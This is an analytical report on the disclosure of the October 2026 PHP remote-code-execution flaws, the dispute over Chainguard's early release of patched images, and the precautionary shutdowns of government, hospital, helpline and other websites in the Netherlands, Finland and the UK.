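The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to update immediately to one of the four patched versions. It had not yet observed any exploitation, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026). Five days later, on 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and ordered federal civilian agencies to patch them by that Thursday. Attempted attacks count as active exploitation under the catalogue's rules, and CISA would not explain what it had seen, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026).

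News reports did not always distinguish between the two stages. At 14:23 UTC on Wednesday, Kelly reported in a headline that agencies were warning operators to patch now or take systems offline. That was a fair summary of the options at the time, but patching had not been possible an hour earlier.

### The dispute over Chainguard

Chainguard, a security firm that distributes software images, had received the patch in advance, as other distributors had. It published PHP images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the announced release and just under six hours before the actual one.

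An attacker could compare the images with older ones to find out what had changed, even though they came with no explanation of the flaws. According to Greig, the Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix "while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release", and that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of work by many parties. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

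Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision on LinkedIn. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out his account. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw itself by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday and helped test the fixes. Lorenc writes that by Tuesday night, other companies covered by the embargo had confirmed that exploits were "in the wild", meaning in use against real systems. He decided to publish after a video call with other researchers.

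Lorenc gave three reasons: Chainguard had needed little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much about the coming fixes was already public, and attackers were already exploiting the flaws. He added that the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation. Chainguard had also made the images available to everyone, not only its customers. He apologised to the PHP maintainers for the extra stress.

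Adermann replied that the claim about exploits was false. He wrote that the reports in the vendors' Slack channel had been about people "probing, trying to exploit", and that no one had reported a successful exploit by the time the patches came out. Barnes, who runs two news sites for PHP developers, agrees. He argues that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

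Barnes points out that the Foundation's statement matches Adermann's version, but Adermann says he wrote that statement, so the match is weak confirmation. CISA is a better source because it had no part in the quarrel, and it had not observed exploitation by 21 October either. Scherzer saw no sign of exploitation in the release managers' chat. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, but this fits Adermann's account, since he says the vendors were also seeing attempts.

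Some of the disagreement is about what "exploitation" covers. Lorenc had evidence of active exploitation under the rules of CISA's catalogue, which include attempts, but not by Adermann's standard. The PHP team had used the same phrase in its announcement without defining it. But the team had reserved the right to release the patch to everyone, and Lorenc's evidence was at most a reason to press it to do so that night. It is much harder to see how the evidence justified one distributor releasing the patch first while the others held back.

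They also disagree about who knew. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says Chainguard acted "without any communication with the PHP team". Both might be true if Lorenc told the vendors without asking the PHP team first, but neither has said exactly whom he told or when.

Lorenc's point that Chainguard found the flaw easily is harder to dismiss. His company found it in one night after hearing that something was coming in PHP. The leak on 20 October gave everybody the same hint and revealed that the flaws allowed remote code execution. A capable attacker with a good model had almost 23 hours to use that information. If the flaw was as easy to find as Lorenc says, the embargo protected much less by Tuesday night than the Foundation implies in its complaint. Still, Chainguard's images gave attackers a far more precise clue than the leak had.

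There is no good evidence that the images led to an attack. The Foundation had found no working exploit by the time of the release, and after that anyone could study the official patch. The images also brought little benefit. Anyone could download them, but operators who had installed PHP from Debian or Red Hat would have had to change how their sites ran, at short notice, to save six hours.

### Did the early warning help?

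The leak helped attackers, but the PHP team's announcement of the release gave them little new information because the CVE numbers were already public. The announcement also let operators know when to expect a patch. Without it, they would have had only a rumour with the wrong severity score. Constantin writes that the Foundation brought its announcement forward, so it may have intended to give some notice even without the leak.

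Administrators who could act on the notice had Tuesday evening to find out which servers ran PHP and who would be available to update them. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, had correctly worked out the patched version numbers from PHP's pre-release builds, and Poireault published them on Wednesday morning. Firewall operators such as Cloudflare also had rules running before the patch came out.

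It is less clear whether operators were right to close in the meantime. In hindsight, most sites would probably have been safe staying open until Wednesday afternoon. According to Greig, experts outside the original group had found ways to exploit the flaws by Sunday 25 October, four days after they could first see from the patch where to look. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks in those days and then withdrew the claims.

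But an operator on Wednesday morning had seen a severity score of 9.2 and perhaps a video of the attack working, and could not know how far anyone else had got with it. Going offline for a few hours was reasonable if it avoided even a small risk of medical records being stolen, but it is harder to justify for a site with only opening hours and a map, unless the same server also held something more valuable.

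The danger also grew once the patch was out, because attackers could then compare the old code with the new to find the flaws. A site that closed on Wednesday morning and reopened unpatched that evening would have been online at the more dangerous time. The NSA's advice therefore seems better judged than CERT-EU's, because the NSA asked operators to disconnect when the risk was highest, and only if they could not update.

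That condition was hard on sites running unsupported versions. Greig reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. Their operators could take them offline, but without a release time they did not know when they could safely reopen.

Officials and the press judged the warnings differently afterwards. Luxembourg's Cyber Risk Assessment Unit welcomed a "swift response" to the discovery, according to Chronicle.lu's *CERC Welcomes ‘Swift Response’ Following Discovery of PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that the security community faced more scrutiny because the threats it had warned of were slow to appear. His headline indicates that researchers had confirmed successful attacks by then. This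 supports the advice to patch quickly, but doesn't show whether sites needed to close before a patch was available.

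## Dutch government services, infrastructure and media

More and more Dutch sites closed on 21 October as their operators waited for the patch. The national news agency, ANP, reported closures and reopenings throughout the day, and many local outlets reprinted its stories, so the record for individual services is quite detailed.

All times in this table are Dutch local time (CEST). Most are the times of news reports, so a service may have closed or reopened somewhat earlier.

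| Service | Offline by | Back by |
|---|---|---|
| NotuBiz, the council portals of over 100 local governments | 11:38 | Unclear |
| Website of the House of Representatives | 12:40 | Unclear |
| Parts of the network for higher education | 12:40 | 17:13, some services later |
| DigiD website | 13:13 | 20:43 |
| MijnOverheid | 13:13 | About 19:00 |
| Website of the National Cyber Security Centre | 13:13 | Unclear |
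| Website of the data protection authority | 13:13 | 22:43 on 22 October |
| RTL Nieuws website and app | Unclear | 17:07 |
| Website of Rijkswaterstaat (roads and waterways) | Unclear | About 19:00 |

### DigiD and MijnOverheid

DigiD is the login that people in the Netherlands use to identify themselves to public services, such as the tax authority. MijnOverheid ("my government") is a personal portal where they can look up their records and arrange matters such as work or housing. Logius, part of the Interior Ministry, manages and develops both.

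DigiD and MijnOverheid were already offline at about 13:13, when *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported the closures in English. Logius confirmed that it had closed MijnOverheid as a precaution. Late in the afternoon, Prime Minister Rob Jetten wrote on X that both sites would return as soon as it was safe, according to Dagblad010's *Van Weel* (2026).

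Logius closed only DigiD's website. The login screen that many other organisations' sites use kept working throughout, according to Nieuws.nl's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (2026). People who already had a DigiD could still log in to any service that was itself online. The closure was probably a problem mainly for new users and people who were locked out, because people normally use the DigiD website to apply for a login or get help with one.

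Presumably the login runs on different software from the website, or Logius protected it some other way. The working login didn't help MijnOverheid users, because Logius had closed the portal itself, and nobody could look up their records there until the evening.

The DigiD website probably came back online between 19:00 and 20:43, roughly three to five hours after the patch. Most, but not all, of the other sites that Logius manages were back by then. Nieuws.nl reported at 20:43 that the DigiD website was back. Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026) has a timestamp of 23:26 and reports that MijnOverheid was back and DigiD was still down, but it describes the situation at around 19:00. The story may have appeared so late because Dagblad010's own site had been offline that day.

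A wait of several hours was consistent with the forecast of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which said shortly before the release that recovery would take minutes to hours, or longer in some cases, depending on the software version. Hart van Nederland's *Cyberexperts* (2026), a live blog of the day, also quotes the centre's deputy director, Corine Schipper-Derkse, as warning that a second update might be needed if the first did not solve everything. Further fixes were needed, but they came only on 19 November.

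On 30 October, nine days after the shutdowns, DigiD was hit by a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which attackers flooded it with traffic from a network of hacked computers. A Logius spokesperson said in Nieuws.nl's *Meer dan een uur storing DigiD door ddos-aanval* (2026) that the website stayed up this time, but people had trouble logging in. The disruption lasted from 13:22 to 14:49. According to Hart van Nederland's *DigiD en Belastingdienst kort onbereikbaar geweest na aanval* (2026), the tax authority was also briefly unreachable, and thousands of people reported login problems to an outage-tracking site.

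It is not clear whether the tax authority went down because its users could not log in or because the attackers had also targeted it. Either way, those 87 minutes probably stopped more people from using public services than the loss of DigiD's website had over most of a day. Hart van Nederland introduced the attack as the second blow to DigiD after the PHP flaws, but an attack of this kind works by overloading a service and does not need a flaw in PHP.

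### Parliament, roads and emergency information

The website of the House of Representatives was offline by 12:40. A spokesman blamed the PHP flaws, according to Hart van Nederland's *Digitale systemen van overheden en hoger onderwijs uit voorzorg offline* (2026). It is unclear when the site came back.

The operators of several large Dutch sites told visitors only that the sites were closed "for maintenance". Dagblad010's *Website Tweede Kamer uit voorzorg offline om kwetsbaarheden PHP* (2026) reports that the scouting association gave the flaw in PHP as its reason. Visitors who had heard the news could easily suspect that a vague notice was hiding a break-in. Being vague did avoid telling attackers that an organisation used PHP, but they can usually find that out anyway, as W3Techs does for its surveys.

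The website of Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the national roads and waterways, was also offline. Drivers could not see its full overview of current traffic and had to look elsewhere for information about roadworks. The site was back in the early evening, but by then many people had presumably already driven home. In its report on the site's return, ANP mentioned the missing information but no trouble on the roads.

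It is unclear whether the shutdowns reached the Port of Rotterdam, Europe's largest port.

At least 13 of the 25 safety regions, which organise the fire service and disaster response, had no website on Wednesday afternoon. The coastguard's site was also down. Fire engines and emergency calls do not depend on these websites. But if there had been a large fire or chemical leak that afternoon, people in half the country could not have found instructions on their safety region's site. The regions could still have used social media, radio and television.

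The higher education network returned sooner. SURF, which runs it, had installed the patches by late afternoon and expected all its services to be safely available by Thursday morning.

The Dutch data protection authority's website went offline on Wednesday, and ANP reported its return at 22:43 on Thursday, according to Nieuws.nl's *Website Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens weer bereikbaar na PHP-lek* (2026). That was up to 31 hours after the patch. European privacy law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious data breach to this authority, so any that had data stolen through the PHP flaws that week would have needed to reach it. They might still have been able to report a breach during the outage if the authority takes reports through a separate system.

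The agency that houses asylum seekers also got its website back on Thursday. Dagblad010's *Website Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens weer bereikbaar na PHP-lek* (2026) adds that most websites of central government organisations had stayed up on Wednesday. An ANP report from Wednesday had described central government sites as reachable, without the word "most". That was too broad, since Logius and Rijkswaterstaat are part of central government.

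### The cyber security centre

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) closed its website as a precaution and, unlike many others, gave the reason. Its notice, *Our website is temporarily unavailable*, directed visitors to a separate site for security advisories, which was still online. They could also follow the centre on LinkedIn, email it at any hour or phone it during office hours. Organisations that use its incident response services still had their own portal.

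A later version of the NCSC's notice, *Onze website is tijdelijk niet beschikbaar*, announced that patches were available. It also linked to a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the centre was listing software products that use PHP and working out which were vulnerable.

The centre was following its own advice to others when it took its site offline, though this may have looked embarrassing for a security agency. Its most important information was elsewhere. For the rest, it had to rely on LinkedIn and GitHub, while the prime minister used X, all of which belong to American companies. That was slightly uncomfortable for a government with a state secretary for digital sovereignty, who was among those responsible for its letter to parliament the next day.

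1848.nl's *Kwetsbaarheden in Hypertext Preprocessor (PHP)* (2026), the letter to parliament, said that an international partner had informed the NCSC of the flaws. ANP wrongly reported that the flaws had been "discovered" on Wednesday morning, more than two months after their actual discovery. Most Dutch organisations probably first heard of them that morning.

The government's account of the NCSC's advice became milder over time. On the Wednesday evening, the centre called it "necessary" to keep systems offline until they had the update, according to Nieuws.nl's *Websites komen geleidelijk weer online, ziet cybersecuritycentrum* (2026). Six weeks later, the justice minister told parliament in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kathmann over het offline halen van* (Van Weel, 2026) that when the flaws became public, the centre had advised organisations to weigh the risks in deciding whether to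 go offline, with safety and the continuity of crucial processes coming first.

The two statements may refer to different moments, because the centre made the stricter one after the patch was out. Still, the evening statement made no exception for an organisation that provides an essential service and might need weeks to replace an old version of PHP. Van Weel's statement leaves room for such an exception. It also leaves each closure to the operator, which is convenient for a minister who has to answer for the consequences.

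Nieuws.nl's *NCSC* (2026) reports that by Friday 23 October the centre considered the flaws complicated to exploit and large-scale abuse less likely than it had first estimated.

### Municipalities and their shared supplier

NotuBiz runs the websites on which over 100 municipalities, provinces and water boards (the regional authorities that manage water levels and dikes) publish council papers and meeting information. On Wednesday morning, the company switched these sites off as a precaution. It had no indication of a breach.

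Welingelichte Kringen's *Steeds meer websites uit voorzorg offline vanwege ernstige lekken* (2026) lists Amsterdam, Breda, Tilburg, Den Bosch, the province of Fryslân and its water board among those affected. Residents and journalists there could not read council documents or follow a meeting through the portal. According to the article, these portals are not necessarily the municipalities' general websites, so an Amsterdam resident may still have been able to report a broken street light online.

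Other reports blurred this distinction. Omroep Zout's *Gemeenten en ziekenhuis halen website uit de lucht na kritiek lek* (2026), about the region around Utrecht, opens by saying that the websites of nearly all municipalities went offline, but its details are about the council information systems of Bunnik, De Bilt, Zeist and other places, and the province's system. The hospital it mentions, by contrast, had its own website down.

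NotuBiz's decision could therefore count as one closure or as more than a hundred, which makes the total hard to state. Most of the municipal IT departments had no say in it, so a list of affected municipalities does not show that a hundred departments assessed the risk and reached the same conclusion. Sharing a supplier also had an advantage, since NotuBiz could patch its platform for everyone at once. On Wednesday morning, however, the company could not yet say when the portals would be back. ANP reported that evening that the sites of various municipalities had returned, but these may not have included the portals.

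Two days after the patch, over 50 municipal websites were possibly still vulnerable because of outdated PHP software, according to the radio station BNR, which checked more than 900. Hartholt (2026), in *Tientallen gemeentelijke websites nog kwetsbaar na groot PHP-lek*, adds that some sites of ministries and provinces might also be at risk. The Netherlands has fewer than 350 municipalities, so many of them must have several sites, perhaps including some that nobody has maintained for years.

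The 50 sites are about 6% of those that BNR checked. The true share of unpatched sites could be lower, because Linux distributors often patch an older version of PHP instead of moving to a new one, so a patched server can look outdated from outside. It could also be higher if some sites hide their version. Any site still unpatched on 23 October was in more danger than before the release, because attackers could study the patch.

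### News media and political parties

RTL Nieuws, the news service of a commercial broadcaster, took its website and app offline as a precaution. Both were back by 17:07, after a few hours. The technology site Tweakers also closed and was back by 19:08.

ANP also took some of its systems offline, though it is unclear which. It evidently kept the ones it needed for reporting online, because it published news about the closures all day. ANP supplies many outlets, so if it had stopped publishing, the smaller Dutch news sites that depend on it would have had much less to report, even if their own servers were running.

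Other news outlets stayed online. Hart van Nederland opened its live blog at 13:30, and the public broadcaster NOS reported on the flaws.

Several political parties also closed their websites, and some were back online by the time Tweakers was. ANP did not name the parties. Any party that kept membership records on the same server had particularly good reason to be careful, because European law gives data about political opinions some of its strictest protection. The parties also had less to lose by closing than RTL Nieuws did, since few people would have needed a party's website that Wednesday afternoon.

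### Questions in parliament

The cabinet first commented at around 17:00, when the patch was already out. Van Weel said through a spokesperson that the closures affected "our digital society" and that there were no signs yet of active abuse. Hart van Nederland later reported that 71% of its panel wanted to slow down digitalisation after the outages. Respondents may have been more inclined than usual to agree right after a day of running into closed websites, so the figure is weak evidence of a lasting change in opinion.

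On 22 October, member of parliament Kathmann (2026) asked in *Het offline halen van belangrijke websites door een cyberkwetsbaarheid* which websites of the government and other important institutions had been taken offline, and how this had affected citizens and organisations. Van Weel answered on 2 December.

A second set of questions dealt with old software. On 29 October, El Boujdaini (2026), in *Verouderde software bij de overheid naar aanleiding van het PHP-lek*, cited an estimate that 60 to 70% of PHP servers run versions older than the four the PHP project had patched. She asked how the government's security rules, known as BIO2, deal with software that no longer gets updates.

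El Boujdaini's estimate is higher than the nearly 48% that W3Techs gave for October 2025, but it also includes versions 8.0 and 8.1, whereas W3Techs' figure covers only version 7 and older. Her description of the repairs leaves out the source code fixes that the PHP security team published for three unsupported versions. But these fixes were of little use to a municipality with no one who could build PHP from source, so her question was still a good one.

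On 17 September, before the shutdowns, El Boujdaini sent questions about how often outages and maintenance made DigiD unavailable. Van der Burg (2026), the state secretary for the interior, answered them in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid El Boujdaini over de invloed van* on 7 October, two weeks before Logius closed the DigiD website. On 20 November, the government told parliament that it could not answer her questions about old software within the usual three weeks, according to 1848.nl's *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid El Boujdaini over verouderde software bij* (2026).

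## Dutch hospitals, helplines and charities

Kathmann's question about how the closures affected citizens matters most for healthcare and crisis help. The effect there depended on what the closed server did. Some servers only showed information, so visitors lost a web page and could phone instead. Others ran systems that staff used, such as the one many nursing homes use for their residents' medication, and staff had to manage without them. There are no reports that patients went untreated or callers reached nobody at a Dutch hospital, helpline or charity on 21 October because the service itself was lost.

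### Hospitals

Ahli (2026), in *Meerdere sites van ziekenhuizen uit de lucht om PHP-waarschuwing*, listed 14 hospital organisations whose websites were down on the Wednesday afternoon and three more that had lost only certain services. This incomplete list appeared at 15:30, ten minutes before the patch. Kiers (2026), in *Ook sites van ziekenhuizen komen na patch PHP weer online*, reported at 08:49 the next morning which sites were back online.

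| Hospital | Wednesday, 15:30 | Thursday, 08:49 |
|---|---|---|
| Maastricht UMC+, Jeroen Bosch (Den Bosch), St. Jans Gasthuis (Weert) | Site unreachable | Back |
| BovenIJ (Amsterdam), Rode Kruis (Beverwijk), Albert Schweitzer (Dordrecht) | Site unreachable | Unclear |
| Amphia (Breda) | Error message | Back |
| Haaglanden MC (The Hague), St. Antonius (Nieuwegein), Zuyderland (Geleen and Heerlen), Elisabeth-TweeSteden (Tilburg and Waalwijk) | Error message | Unclear |
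| Frisius MC (Leeuwarden and Heerenveen) | Notice of a precautionary closure | Back |
| Nij Smellinghe (Drachten) | Notice of a precautionary closure | Back, with some functions missing |
| Bravis (Roosendaal and Bergen op Zoom) | Maintenance notice naming PHP2Shell | Unclear |
| Franciscus (Rotterdam and Schiedam) | Patient leaflets unavailable | Unclear |
| Gelre (Apeldoorn and Zutphen), Beatrix (Gorinchem) | Patient Journey App unavailable | Unclear |

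Dagblad010 reported that some hospital sites were back online by Wednesday evening. Others were still offline on Thursday morning, more than 17 hours after the patch, but Kiers did not name them.

There are no reports of cancelled appointments or operations, as one would expect if the hospitals had closed only their public websites. Doctors and nurses do not need those sites to treat patients. Patients who wanted to check visiting hours or find a department had to phone.

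The leaflets at Franciscus were also only web pages, but some patients may have needed them urgently, for instance to check when to stop eating before an operation. Anyone with an operation on Thursday morning who had not yet read the instructions would have had to call the hospital.

Patients at Gelre and Beatrix use the Patient Journey App to send their doctors measurements they take at home, among other things. Neither hospital could restore the app itself, because both had to wait for their suppliers to update its security. In the meantime, doctors could presumably have phoned patients for their readings, though this is practical for a few patients but not for hundreds. It is unclear how many people were sending measurements this way or how long the app was unavailable.

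It is less clear whether patients could still reach their own records. Rijnstate, a hospital in Arnhem, does not use PHP, and its website stayed up, but it warned patients that they might have trouble logging in to its portal through DigiD. The warning was probably unnecessary, since Logius had closed DigiD's website but kept the login working. Patients of hospitals that closed their whole site lost the usual link to the portal, even if the portal was running on another server.

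Not every portal problem that autumn had to do with PHP. Elisabeth-TweeSteden closed its patient portal as a precaution over a weekend in September, after what it called signals from an external party. Patients could log in again by 28 September, according to Skipr's *Ziekenhuizen* (2026). Nothing links that closure to the PHP flaws, which became public more than three weeks later. On 21 October itself, the patient portal of MST, a hospital in Enschede, was down for hours. The cause is unclear, so that outage may also have been unrelated to PHP.

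### Medication in nursing homes

Medimo, which many Dutch nursing homes use to manage medication, was probably the most important healthcare system to go offline. It runs on PHP and shut down as a precaution, so care workers could not use its app.

Nursing homes could still look up each resident's medication in digital backup lists. These were up to date, according to *Medicatie verpleeghuizen valt tijdens PHP-softwarelek terug op back-up-systemen* (Kiers, 2026), which relays a report by the newspaper *NRC*. No resident was known to have come to harm. Medimo was back by the end of the afternoon, so it cannot have stayed offline long after the patch.

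Drimble's *Ook het medicatiesysteem in verpleeghuizen ging woensdag offline* (2026), a summary of the *NRC* report, describes the usual medication logistics in homes for the elderly as impossible that day. This is compatible with the more reassuring version, because the homes lost their usual way of working but still gave residents their medication.

They could not have gone on like this indefinitely, because doctors change prescriptions through Medimo and the backup lists become less accurate the longer it is offline. If a doctor halves a resident's dose of a blood thinner at noon, a list from that morning still shows the old dose, and the evening nurse will give twice the intended amount unless the doctor has passed on the change some other way. A phone call or a note is enough for one such change, but after several days a home might have dozens to keep track of, and a mistake becomes much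 more likely.

Closing Medimo was still easier to justify than closing many ordinary websites, because an attacker who took over its server might have been able to change doses as well as read them. Care workers will check the backup list if they know the system is down, but they have no reason to doubt a false dose in a working app. Being offline for one afternoon was probably the smaller risk for homes with current lists, though the choice would have been much harder for a home without them.

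### The helplines

Several Dutch helplines also lost their websites. The times in the table are again those of news reports.

| Service | Website | Phone and chat |
|---|---|---|
| 113 (suicide prevention) | Offline for much of Wednesday, back by 23:48 | Both open |
| Centrum Seksueel Geweld (sexual violence) | Still offline at 23:48 on Wednesday, back by 06:39 on Thursday | No reported problems |
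| Veilig Thuis (domestic abuse) | Some local sites still offline at 06:39 on Thursday | No reported problems |
| Meld Misdaad Anoniem (anonymous crime reports) | Still offline at 06:39 on Thursday | Phone open, possibly busier than usual |

People could still call or chat with 113 while its website was down, according to Hart van Nederland's *Aantal belangrijke websites nog steeds offline* (2026). The service's name is also its phone number, so anyone who remembered the name knew what to dial. The chat presumably ran on a different system, but people who normally opened it from the website may not have known how else to reach it.

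The Centrum Seksueel Geweld helps people after a rape or sexual assault. Its site was among those still offline late on Wednesday evening, according to Drimble's *Belangrijke sites als Centrum Seksueel Geweld nog offline door veiligheidslek* (2026), which summarises a report by RTL. A one-night delay can matter because some medical help works only in the first few days. Drugs that prevent HIV infection, for example, must be started within 72 hours. The centre also has a phone line, which nobody reported had failed, but someone looking for help online that evening might not have found the number.

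Veilig Thuis gives advice on domestic violence and child abuse and takes reports of them. Its local branches have their own websites, and those for Haaglanden (the area around The Hague), Rotterdam-Rijnmond and Hollands Midden were still down on Thursday morning. It is unclear when they returned. Hart van Nederland mentioned only local sites, so the national one may have been available.

Meld Misdaad Anoniem takes anonymous tips about crimes. Its website was also still offline on Thursday morning, and it is unclear when it came back. The organisation warned that its phone line might be busier than usual, perhaps because people were calling instead of using the site. It had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because an attacker in control of the server might have been able to read tips sent through the site or find out where they came from, which would be dangerous for some informants.

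For these services, a working phone line cannot fully replace a website. A woman who lives with a violent partner may be able to read a page on her phone while he is in the next room, but not make a call. Others may want to read about what will happen before they speak to anyone. For these people, losing the website could be almost as bad as losing the service.

A helpline could have reduced this problem without leaving its site open to attack by displaying a fixed message with its phone number and a few lines of advice. It is unclear which of the four helplines did this.

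### Stichting Ambulance Wens

Stichting Ambulance Wens is a charity that takes seriously ill people on a last trip of their choice. Its public website came back on Wednesday, but Dagblad010 reported that at around 19:00 the charity still could not reach its digital planning system, which holds information about patients' last wishes. A spokesperson expected the problem to be solved at any moment.

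The foundation got its planning back, apparently later that evening. Hart van Nederland reported the foundation's announcement that it again had the details for the next day's wishes and that the planned trips could go ahead. There are no reports of trips being cancelled on Wednesday or Thursday.

The charity's website was working at 19:00, but its staff could not see the information they needed for the next day. ANP had listed the charity as back online. Other organisations on such lists may have had similar problems, so the lists are better evidence of when visitors could read a site than of when staff could do their jobs.

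The planning was also more urgent than the public site. If the site had stayed down until Friday, some people might have made a request or a donation two days later, but a trip for a dying patient cannot always wait two days. Without the planning, an ambulance crew would need to find out from somewhere else whom to collect, where to go and what care the patient needed on the way. It is unclear whether the charity had a printed copy as a backup.

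### Was anyone harmed?

Ahli and Kiers both quoted the Dutch hospital association as saying it then had no reason to think the flaws had led to a hack of any member. The wording was the same on Wednesday afternoon and Thursday morning, so the second report probably does not reflect a new check.

Frisius MC and Nij Smellinghe posted notices telling visitors that their data were not in danger. On Thursday morning, St. Antonius said that the vulnerability had not led to the loss or theft of personal data. There is no sign that these statements were wrong, but it was early to be so sure. The hacker Wouter van Dongen, who tests security for a living, warned in Hart van Nederland's *LIVE* (2026) that attackers might already have left themselves a hidden way back in, which a patch would not remove. A hospital can rule this out only by examining its servers, and St. Antonius did not explain what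 it had checked.

Harm would probably have come to light more easily in a hospital or nursing home than at a helpline. Nursing home staff, for example, would have noticed a missed round of medication. There are no reports of harm to anyone who tried to contact the four helplines either, but this is weaker evidence. Meld Misdaad Anoniem could see how busy its phone line was, but not how many people found the website down and decided not to call.

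## Finland, the United Kingdom, Wikimedia and other shutdowns abroad

In Finland, one agency decided on shutdowns for much of central government, whereas in the Netherlands each organisation or its supplier decided. Some Finnish services were still unavailable two days later. The table lists the best-documented shutdowns outside the Netherlands, all in response to the PHP flaws. Times are in UTC.

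| Operator | What closed | Offline from | Back by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valtori (Finnish central government) | Many public websites and online services | 21 October, 09:45 | Main services for citizens by 23 October, 11:10; others later |
| City of Oulu, Finland | Website | 21 October | Unclear |
| British government | 32 websites, by one count | 22 October or earlier | Unclear |
| Edinburgh City Council | Website | 21 October, afternoon | Unclear |
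| Wikimedia Foundation | Many supporting services | 21 October | 22 October, 00:30; some possibly later |
| Internet Archive | Some services | 21 October | Unclear, but the closure was brief |
| CNIL (French data protection authority) | Website | 21 October, before the patch | Unclear |
| Nintendo | Some services | 21 October | Unclear |

### Finland

Valtori, the Finnish government's ICT centre, began restricting incoming traffic from the public internet at 12:45 Finnish time on 21 October, according to Helsinki Times' *Government websites shut down in Finland over critical security flaws* (2026). That was almost four hours before the patch came out. Finland's Cyber Security Centre had already warned that day of two unpatched critical flaws. The PHP team had said the fix would come out at 17:00 Finnish time, so Valtori could expect its services to be closed for at least the afternoon.

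Shortly after 13:00, Hannu Naumanen, Valtori's director general for information management, told the news agency STT that the shutdown had begun. It was a precaution, not a response to a break-in. Demokraatti's *Valtori* (2026), which carries the STT report, adds that Naumanen would not say which services were affected. He may have wanted to avoid giving attackers a list of government systems that run PHP. But anyone could see which sites had stopped responding, and people who needed a public service that afternoon had to try each site.

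The Finnish government's website was partly available on Wednesday. Ortutay reports that visitors saw a message saying that government websites had a temporary disruption and would be fully or partly unavailable until it was resolved. Her summary of the message includes no cause or expected return time.

The National Land Survey, which keeps Finland's property register, was one of the first to close its site. Lapin Kansa's *Moni verkkopalvelu oli keskiviikkona nurin vakavan tietoturvauhan vuoksi* (2026) reported that evening that library websites were down too. The northern city of Oulu's web pages were also down, according to Tilvis and Korpela (2026), in *Suuri joukko verkkopalveluita oli keskiviikkona nurin ja käyttöön otettiin isoja korjaustoimia*. InternetUA's *У Фінляндії призупинили роботу державних вебсайтів через вразливості у програмному забезпеченні* (2026), citing the public broadcaster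 Yle, adds the Finnish Film Foundation, the Helsinki Book Fair and some of Yle's own services. The book fair normally takes place in late October, so its site probably closed when visitors most needed it. Valtori manages systems for central government, so the cities, the book fair and Yle presumably decided for themselves what to close.

The effects on health and tax services were more serious, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Цифровой блэкаут в Финляндии* (2026), published by the Russian news site Life.ru, which receives state funding, relays a Yle report of disruptions to both, including some login functions. By 23 October, the medical records service OmaKanta was available again, but parts of the tax portal OmaVero were not. The Meteorological Institute's site and a Justice Ministry portal had also had problems. Life.ru would not be a good source on its own, but its account of a slow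 recovery agrees with what Valtori told STT.

Valtori had started installing the patch by early evening on Wednesday, but it warned the same evening that services might take weeks to return, partly because staff had to test each system carefully after updating it. Demokraatti's headline, *Valtorilta ikävä ilmoitus* (2026), called the announcement unpleasant.

On Friday at 14:10, Lapin Kansa's *Valtori* (2026) quoted Naumanen as saying that the important systems affecting citizens had been fixed. These included the Suomi.fi login for public services, the population register and the police's online services. He said updating everything would take more than a week. Valtori still knew of no active exploitation.

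"Fixed" does not necessarily mean that all three had been offline, since Valtori could have patched some of them while they were running. This matters most for the Suomi.fi login, because without it people cannot get into other services, even ones that are working normally. The Dutch agency Logius avoided this problem by closing DigiD's website but leaving its login on. It is unclear whether Valtori also kept the Finnish login running, or how long any trouble with it lasted.

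The main Finnish services therefore took up to two days to return, whereas DigiD's website came back within about five hours of the patch. Testing may explain some of the difference, because PHP 8.5.12 contained dozens of unrelated changes and a mistake in the population register could cause problems in every service that relies on it. Valtori also had many more systems to update than an operator with one website. Its staff could not test everything at once, so some simple sites may have stayed closed only because they were a low priority.

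### The United Kingdom

The British government also closed sites centrally, though apparently fewer. McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, reports that a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords on Thursday 22 October that the sites were closed to protect data. BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code* puts the number at 32, which fits McElroy's "dozens". BriefTea is a digest of other outlets' news and credits this story to the *Guardian*. It also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said on Thursday that there were "no indications" of an intrusion.

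It is unclear which 32 sites closed or for how long. One likely reason more did not close is that British departments publish most of their information on a single site, GOV.UK, which runs mainly on the programming language Ruby rather than PHP. Closing 32 smaller sites would then have inconvenienced far fewer people than closing GOV.UK.

Edinburgh City Council took its website offline on the Wednesday afternoon, according to *Edinburgh city council website taken offline as critical cybersecurity flaw forces shutdowns* (O'Sullivan, 2026). The patch came out at 14:40 British time, so the council may have closed the site shortly before or shortly after the release. Closing it afterwards could still make sense if staff needed a few hours to install and test the patch, because the risk was growing by then.

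Modern Scot's *Scottish Council and NHS Websites Went Dark Over a Software Flaw* (2026) reports that Scottish councils besides Edinburgh's closed their websites, as did several health boards, which run the public hospitals. As with the Dutch hospitals, losing a public website need not have affected treatment.

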